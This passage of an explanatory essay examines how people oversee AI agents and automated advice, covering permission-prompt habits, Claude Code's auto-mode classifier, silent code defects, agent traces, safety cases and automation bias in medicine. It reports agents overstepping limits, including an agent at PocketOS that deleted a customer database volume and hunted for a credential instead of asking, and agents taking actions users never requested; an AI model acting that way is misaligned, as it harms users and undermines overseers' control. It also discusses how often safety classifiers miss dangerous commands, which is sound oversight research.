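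It is hard to say how much more. Anthropic's usage data show that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. The figure shows very little by itself, because if ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users' avoidance of prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule broad enough to let almost any code run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Reviewers also seem to get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience.

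Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial environment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

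People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

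Bad actions were common in Yan's study and very rare in Anthropic's, but prevalence may not be the only reason for the difference. Yan also tested a version in which a model let eight harmless actions through and showed people only the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. People then blocked 54%, so a higher concentration of bad actions didn't help. Yan's prompts described each action and its consequences in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. The plain descriptions or the small number of prompts could matter as much as prevalence.

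In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, wants more independent confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm. His assessment seems about right. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier is safer than a person clicking through a long series of prompts, but it can't show that the classifier is safer than a person who is paying attention. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, though its experiment suggests that this will work only if such reviews are few.

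### Why people reject plans

The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in words that users can compare with what they wanted. Planning is also the part of the job that users mostly keep for themselves.

The figure shows that people engage with plans, and we can't say the same of the prompts. It doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in plans. A user can reject a plan because it is too elaborate or because it gave them a better idea, and there is no count of the bad plans that people approved.

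There is also reason to think their engagement is useful. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions that Yang and colleagues recorded across three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker, however capable, could have had access to the rule, but in ordinary work the user would often know it. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the out-of-bounds actions instead of 67%, and blocked 2% of the allowed ones instead of 42%. When the three agents started the tasks again with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. Those sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would forget some limits. Even so, a person's attention seems better used in taking a minute to state the limits before the agent starts than in answering a hundred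 prompts afterwards.

Approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task when it decided to delete a volume, and nobody would have had reason to include deletion in a plan for that task. A classifier has to catch such improvised steps, or a firm limit on what the agent can reach has to prevent them.

### Interrupting, and being asked

Users had been moving away from step-by-step approval before auto mode became the default. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced users chose full automatic approval more often than newer users did, and they also interrupted more often. These findings are compatible because someone who approves each action beforehand seldom needs to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest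 tasks doubled.

It is less clear whether interrupting protects anyone. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Even experienced users let most turns run without interrupting, and the study doesn't show whether they were watching and satisfied or away from the screen.

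The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. These questions are more informative than prompts triggered by a type of command, because the agent asks them when it has found something it can't settle. But this depends on the agent noticing its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needlessly or fail to stop at the right moment. Another 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials or access, whereas the agent at PocketOS, which also lacked a working credential, went looking for one instead of asking.

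## Checking work that nobody followed

An agent that runs without approval prompts hands over its work when it has finished. The person can then take as long as they like to review it, but has to judge the result without having followed how the agent produced it.

Suppose someone asks an agent how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Three kinds of evidence could help them check the answer. The *output* is a dollar amount. The *trace* is the record of the agent's steps, such as the pages it opened, the prices it read and how it added them up. An *independent test* doesn't rely on the agent's account, and could involve finding the prices on the aquarium's website and redoing the calculation.

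An agent's output can look plausible even when it is wrong. The trace may show where a mistake came in, but it takes time to read, and the agent wrote most of it. An independent test can catch the mistake, but only if it happens to cover the part that is wrong.

### Defects that pass the tests

People who test an agent's code often test the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to get the code to pass a set of ready-made checks, and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two more, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks.

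One job was to work out members' bills from charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They nearly always did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have exposed the defect:

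| How far participants got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the job | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted test. The biggest loss came from general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

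Participants also had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 jobs (79%) where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

Skill and feedback seem to help more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. After three jobs, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better.

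A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct job came in between. Those 11 jobs came from just six people, and at the overall rate of 39% they would have fixed about four, only about three more than they did. Overall, participants also did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one, fixing about 40% in both cases. The result is only suggestive, as Dissanayake and colleagues say.

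The 39% isn't a general detection rate either. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only one in 12 fixed a scheduling defect that merged back-to-back classes. Four of the six jobs contained a defect, probably a far higher proportion than developers meet in ordinary work, and people tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rarer. On the other hand, one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low stakes, so someone who has to maintain the code might look harder.

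### Reading the agent's steps

If testing an agent's output is unreliable, reviewers can instead examine how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to answer questions and carry out tasks. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

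In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, including the aquarium question. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question gave a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that recorded three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

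The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written justification linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible order of steps without showing whether the agent did each one properly.

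For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist, with links from each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with this interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall, participants' judgements were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, which is no meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace.

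The new interface also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace. The sample is small, but the effect has a plausible explanation. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, which made that reasoning easier to read but no more reliable. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick.

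A trace also leaves out whatever the agent didn't do. One participant pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. The list of assumptions partly made up for this. For example, the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less at the aquarium. Someone who reads "assumed non-resident" can correct it immediately, but they would notice the omission in a log of page visits only if they already knew about the discount.

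### Shortcuts developers take

Developers at work seldom check as thoroughly as people in these studies could. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Nearly all of the developers used agents several times a week or more, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and talked mostly about reviewing its code afterwards. Many found this slow because they hadn't written the code. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again, since the fix might have changed other parts.

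To save time, some of them judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That assumption failed in the silent-defect experiment, although the checks there were deliberately thin. Others skimmed summaries or the names and inputs of functions, looking for anything odd.

The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but two agents can easily misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

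One developer, however, read and approved every line of "serious" software, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Developers were much more relaxed about prototypes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for small jobs. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small pieces of work. The same shortcuts are riskier when an agent returns a day's worth of changes.

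### When a checker can do without understanding

One of the developers said that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted and a person took full responsibility for them. The code could then be a "complete black box".

Mathematics comes closest to meeting this condition. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, an author states a theorem formally and supplies a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept a 100,000-line proof by an AI system without following any of it.

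People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because these can't be negative. A statement that uses subtraction may therefore look right but mean something other than what its author intended. An author may also accidentally give a theorem two conditions that contradict each other. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion, because nothing could meet both conditions. A person has to catch such errors by reading the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

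Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that even when someone has proved a program correct, people need to know whether the model behind the proof fits the real system, whether there are doubts about the properties the proof covers, and how far they can trust the tools.

The billing job was fairly close to this ideal. Participants had a full list of requirements, so they could have tested each one without reading the code. Tests are weaker than a proof because they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Still, one good test per requirement would have exposed most of the silent defects.

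Most operational decisions come without a list of the properties that matter. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Other participants changed what they wanted once they saw the first results. Nobody at PocketOS had thought to forbid its agent from deleting the customer database. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that formal methods rely on people being able to specify the properties that matter. People can often specify some of them. For instance, a program can check that a hospital rota leaves no shift empty, but someone who knows the staff still has to judge whether the rota will work.

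### Making authors explain their papers

At least one academic community has decided that a correct theorem is not enough if nobody understands it. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions, and about the number of papers. They received about 800 in each of the last two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665.

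STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions and requires them to disclose any substantial use of AI. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not with giving the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

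Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, originally because of the pandemic. Those videos were for people who wanted to see the talks, whereas the new ones are for reviewers, as evidence of what the authors understand. STOC won't publish the new ones.

A good reason to ask for an explanation is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Bloomfield cites. People tend to think they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step, so preparing a talk may show authors how little they know.

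But reviewers can't ask a recording questions, and the organisers were worried about authors who can't answer them. An author could also rehearse an AI-written script. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. The video doesn't show that the proof is correct either, since an author can explain a flawed proof fluently. STOC also doesn't allow authors to use the video to correct errors or fill gaps in the paper.

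STOC describes the rules as experiments. Nobody knows yet how well they work, because STOC won't announce its decisions until February 2027. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, instead limits authors to 20 papers each and newcomers to one. This reduces the number of papers but doesn't test what anyone understands.

### Assessing the decision-maker's understanding

Companies that deploy AI agents face a similar problem with their own documents. In nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, engineers write a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to be a sign that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this can no longer be assumed, because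 people write under time pressure and AI tools can produce coherent documents that nobody has properly understood.

One proposal would require whoever makes the decision to show that they understand it. First, experts set out why the available understanding is good enough, including the evidence for it and the simplifications it depends on. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement covering the argument that the system is safe (the safety case), the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making rather than some alternative. For each of these, they have to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict how it would change under other conditions, challenge it and revise it. In one proposed test, they defend the safety case without help from AI. In another, they have to respond to a plausible but flawed AI-generated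 argument.

Nobody can master every detail, so decision-makers state which parts they can explain themselves, which they take on trust, and why that trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager who doesn't know how an evaluation works might need only its result. But if the decision depends on an assumption the manager only half understands, they must learn more, justify relying on someone who understands it, or not go ahead.

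Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks trying this out on a fictional company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The team began with a real safety case from Google DeepMind, an argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). That case covered only Google's internal use and relied on Google's own oversight. Its threshold for severe harm was probably above $1 billion, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team concluded that it couldn't justify the deployment as first proposed, so it added controls to the design and changed the decision to whether the company should invest in further controls and evidence.

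However, the team designed the tests of understanding but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a safety case from one who has merely read it. The tests are essential to the proposal, because the confidence ratings in the silent-defect experiment suggest that people's own assurances are unreliable. Encouragingly, writing the personal statements did make team members notice gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case. But a chief executive who had not worked on it would presumably have many more gaps.

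Trust is another difficulty. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain. Organisations have always worked this way, but Dykstra argues that relying on AI agents is different because colleagues can be questioned and held responsible, work at a speed that reviewers can keep up with, and often say when they are unsure. An agent tends to sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. If the safety engineers rely on an agent's analysis, everyone above them has less reason for trust than they would if the chain consisted only of people.

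A safety case can also be coherent but wrong, for example because it omits awkward facts or defines the system too narrowly. Barrett and colleagues include questions to detect this, and ask decision-makers to investigate any feeling of unease. But people who know the system only through its safety case will have trouble noticing what is missing, much like someone who knows the aquarium's prices only through the agent's trace.

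Finally, the method is slow, although time pressure is one of the problems it is meant to address. After 12 weeks, the team had still not analysed the remaining risk, partly because the company was fictional and there was little real evidence about it. A company might reasonably spend that long deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it couldn't spend that long on each piece of work the agent delivers.

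## When people follow or override a machine's advice

Nobody can check everything a busy agent produces, so people have to take some of it on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Reliance* is the act of depending on the agent. The two usually occur together, but a pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

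*Calibrated reliance* means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This requires more than the right average level of trust. Suppose a coding agent nearly always writes good tests but often botches changes to a database. A developer who trusts it moderately with everything may be right on average but will still accept bad database changes and waste time checking good tests. Lee and See call the ability to recognize such differences the *resolution* of trust.

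Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't notice that its automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

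Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to underuse or ignore automation. These false alarms often occur because designers overlook how rare the real event is. When real faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good, as with Claude Code's classifier, where most blocks are false. People who come to ignore such alarms are responding sensibly to what they have seen.

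### Following bad advice, and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an *error of commission* when they act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. A developer who reads an agent's report of three bugs and never looks for a fourth also makes an error of omission.

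Errors of commission are easier to study, because a researcher can plant wrong advice and count how many people take it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers chose the errors, so these figures show how strongly wrong advice can influence people, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

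Training in AI doesn't seem to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions.

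People follow a machine's advice partly to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. An interface that lets people accept with one click but asks them to type a reason for disagreeing therefore encourages automation bias.

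### When overriding helps

A reviewer can also do harm by overriding advice that was right. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. After review, the correct answers consist of those the reviewer left alone and the errors the reviewer fixed:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

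Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Subtracting that leaves (1 − a)d − af, so review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)d > af.

A system that is 95% accurate gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed about 40% of silent defects. A reviewer who caught 40% of the wrong answers would correct 20, but the review would add more errors than it removed if the reviewer also overturned more than 20 of the 950 correct answers.

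| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 answers, if d = 40% | Review helps only if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 3% of correct answers therefore raises the accuracy of a system that is 90% accurate but lowers the accuracy of one that is 95% accurate. If an organisation upgrades its AI and keeps the same reviewers, they could start making its results worse without the organisation noticing.

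The formula assumes that overriding an error always corrects it, which is true for yes-or-no questions. When there are many possible answers, a reviewer may replace one mistake with another, and if that happens half the time, the limits in the last column halve. The formula also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, and this assumption matters more. If letting an error through is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the limit for a 95% accurate system rises from 2.1% to 21%. This justifies keeping a cautious reviewer on irreversible actions, provided the reviewer catches a reasonable share of the dangerous ones.

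We can work out *d* and *f* for a real group of reviewers from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites medical texts, and could then change their own.

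The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. When CORA was wrong, the physicians still reached the correct answer 34% of the time. When it was right, they ended up with a wrong answer 10.4% of the time. Given how often they corrected CORA's errors, that second rate would have had to be below 4.8% for their review to improve on CORA's accuracy. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, much better than the 70.8% they managed alone but worse than the 87.5% they would have reached by copying CORA every time.

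These physicians caught CORA's errors only when they already had the right answer and didn't need the advice. In all 31 cases where CORA was wrong and the physician ended up right, the physician had the right answer before seeing the advice and kept it. In the 44 cases where both were wrong at first, no physician found the right answer.

An organisation has to measure its staff and its AI together to find *d* and *f*, because it can't infer them from how well either performs alone. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which people's ability with AI was a distinct trait from their ability alone, and another in which an AI's own accuracy didn't predict the accuracy of people using it.

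### Better than the person, worse than the machine

CORA's physicians did better than they would have alone but worse than the machine, which is a common result. The standard earlier evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

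Results varied widely around this average. When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the person and the AI alone. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 higher, although with only 34 results this gain could be chance. Which of the two was better alone mattered even more. The combination scored 0.46 higher than the better one when that was the person, and 0.54 lower when it was the AI.

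One experiment in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI scored 73% both on spotting fake hotel reviews and on identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits what happened with CORA. If they are right, this is discouraging, because people most want to use AI systems that do the task better than they can.

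Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to think the problem was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. An October 2026 update suggests that the problem persists. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and gathered results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone.

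The direction of that result is more certain than its size, since leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in it are probably much less capable than those now in use. Stronger models would be more likely to outperform people working alone, and combinations of people and AI have done worst in those cases.

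This doesn't mean that the average organisation should remove its reviewers. The experiments compare each combination of person and machine with whichever did better alone, and an organisation often doesn't know in advance which that will be. They also score performance on a set task, where a rare disaster may count no more than any other mistake.

Ignoring good advice can be as much of a problem as following bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors with difficult cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study's 50 physicians had a median score of 76% in the group with GPT-4 and 74% in the group with conventional resources, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians with GPT-4 either didn't use better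 answers it gave them or didn't get such answers from it.

The update also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, so dividing the work may be better than having a person review everything. These comparisons were exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. But the idea fits the formula, because a person who does only the parts they are better at has fewer chances to overturn correct answers.

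### What advice does to an expert's estimate

Advice can shift a judgement without replacing it. People often give too much weight to a number they have been shown, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

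The percentage of tumour cells in a sample matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, and counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true percentage.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But when experts switched sides of the threshold in line with the AI, they moved from the right side to the wrong one (38 of the 560 assessments) slightly more often than from wrong to right (29).

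Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. But some of the 38 may have happened without the AI's influence. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the threshold on their own, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

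The experts' final estimates were close to an average of their own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44). An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Averaging makes sense when two estimates are independent and equally good, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though by less.

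Under time pressure, people gave the AI's advice more weight, 0.48 compared with 0.41. There were 19 harmful changes of mind in each condition, but the resulting estimates were 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to measure this difference precisely, and earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more. If it does, operators will rely on the machine more when they have less time to notice its errors.

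### Explanations and citations

A good explanation should help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but in practice explanations may make people accept more of both. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the AI's advice came with an explanation. The explanations may have improved their judgement, but where the AI is better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more would produce the same gain.

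The CORA study shows both effects. When a physician had the wrong answer and CORA had the right one, the physician switched in 77% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support CORA, and in 34% if none did. When the physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, the physician kept that right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

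The physicians had good reason to follow answers with supporting citations. When most of those who rated a question saw a supporting citation, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But this approach failed when CORA was wrong despite good citations, which is when a reviewer was most needed. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations experimentally, so the wrong answers with good citations may also have been more convincing for other reasons.

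An explanation tends to share an answer's mistakes when the same system produces both. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a checklist to explain an agent's work, but it left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

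### Confidence ratings

A rating from outside the system might do better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

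This is the most promising result for any of the remedies, but the test was favourable. Half the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was often justified. With a system that is 95% accurate, even a good warning light would produce many false alarms, and people might learn to ignore it or start to reject correct advice. The errors were also planted, and other models may spot these more easily than the mistakes language models make naturally, which they may make themselves. The overall score doesn't separate errors caught from correct answers overturned, so it doesn't show whether the light would help with a highly accurate system. The light also requires three more model judgements for every recommendation.

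In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The systems studied were mostly older ones, and a confidence rating can only help if it is lower when the system is wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they can accept advice. It should reduce anchoring, since people can't be drawn towards an answer they haven't seen. It might also prevent errors of omission. Explanations and ratings can't easily do that, because they accompany something the system has already flagged. A radiologist who searches the whole scan before seeing the software's marks has at least looked at the areas the software left unmarked.

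There is little evidence that people make better decisions when they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. The physicians in the CORA study also answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer straight away, so we can't tell whether physicians would have given up more correct answers if they hadn't answered first.

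Committing to an answer first may also make people stubborn. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the physician ended up wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and not adopted CORA's. Deciding first could therefore raise both *d* and *f*, which helps with a mediocre system but hurts with a very accurate one.

The method also takes time on every case, including those the AI gets right. That may be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist would have read anyway, and reading it first gives the radiologist practice. But when a coding agent returns thousands of changed lines, a developer who decided first would have to write the program. The developer could more realistically decide in advance what a correct result must be, such as a zero balance after a full refund, and then check the agent's work against it.

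## Taking back control, and keeping the skill to do it

Sometimes a machine stops and a person has to do its job, not just reject its advice. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads messages on a phone. Roadworks ahead have covered the lane markings, so the car can't keep driving itself, and an alert sounds. The driver has to look up, take the wheel, work out where the other cars are and what they are about to do, choose between braking and changing lane, and act. The driver has to do all of this within the time budget, which ends when the car reaches the roadworks.

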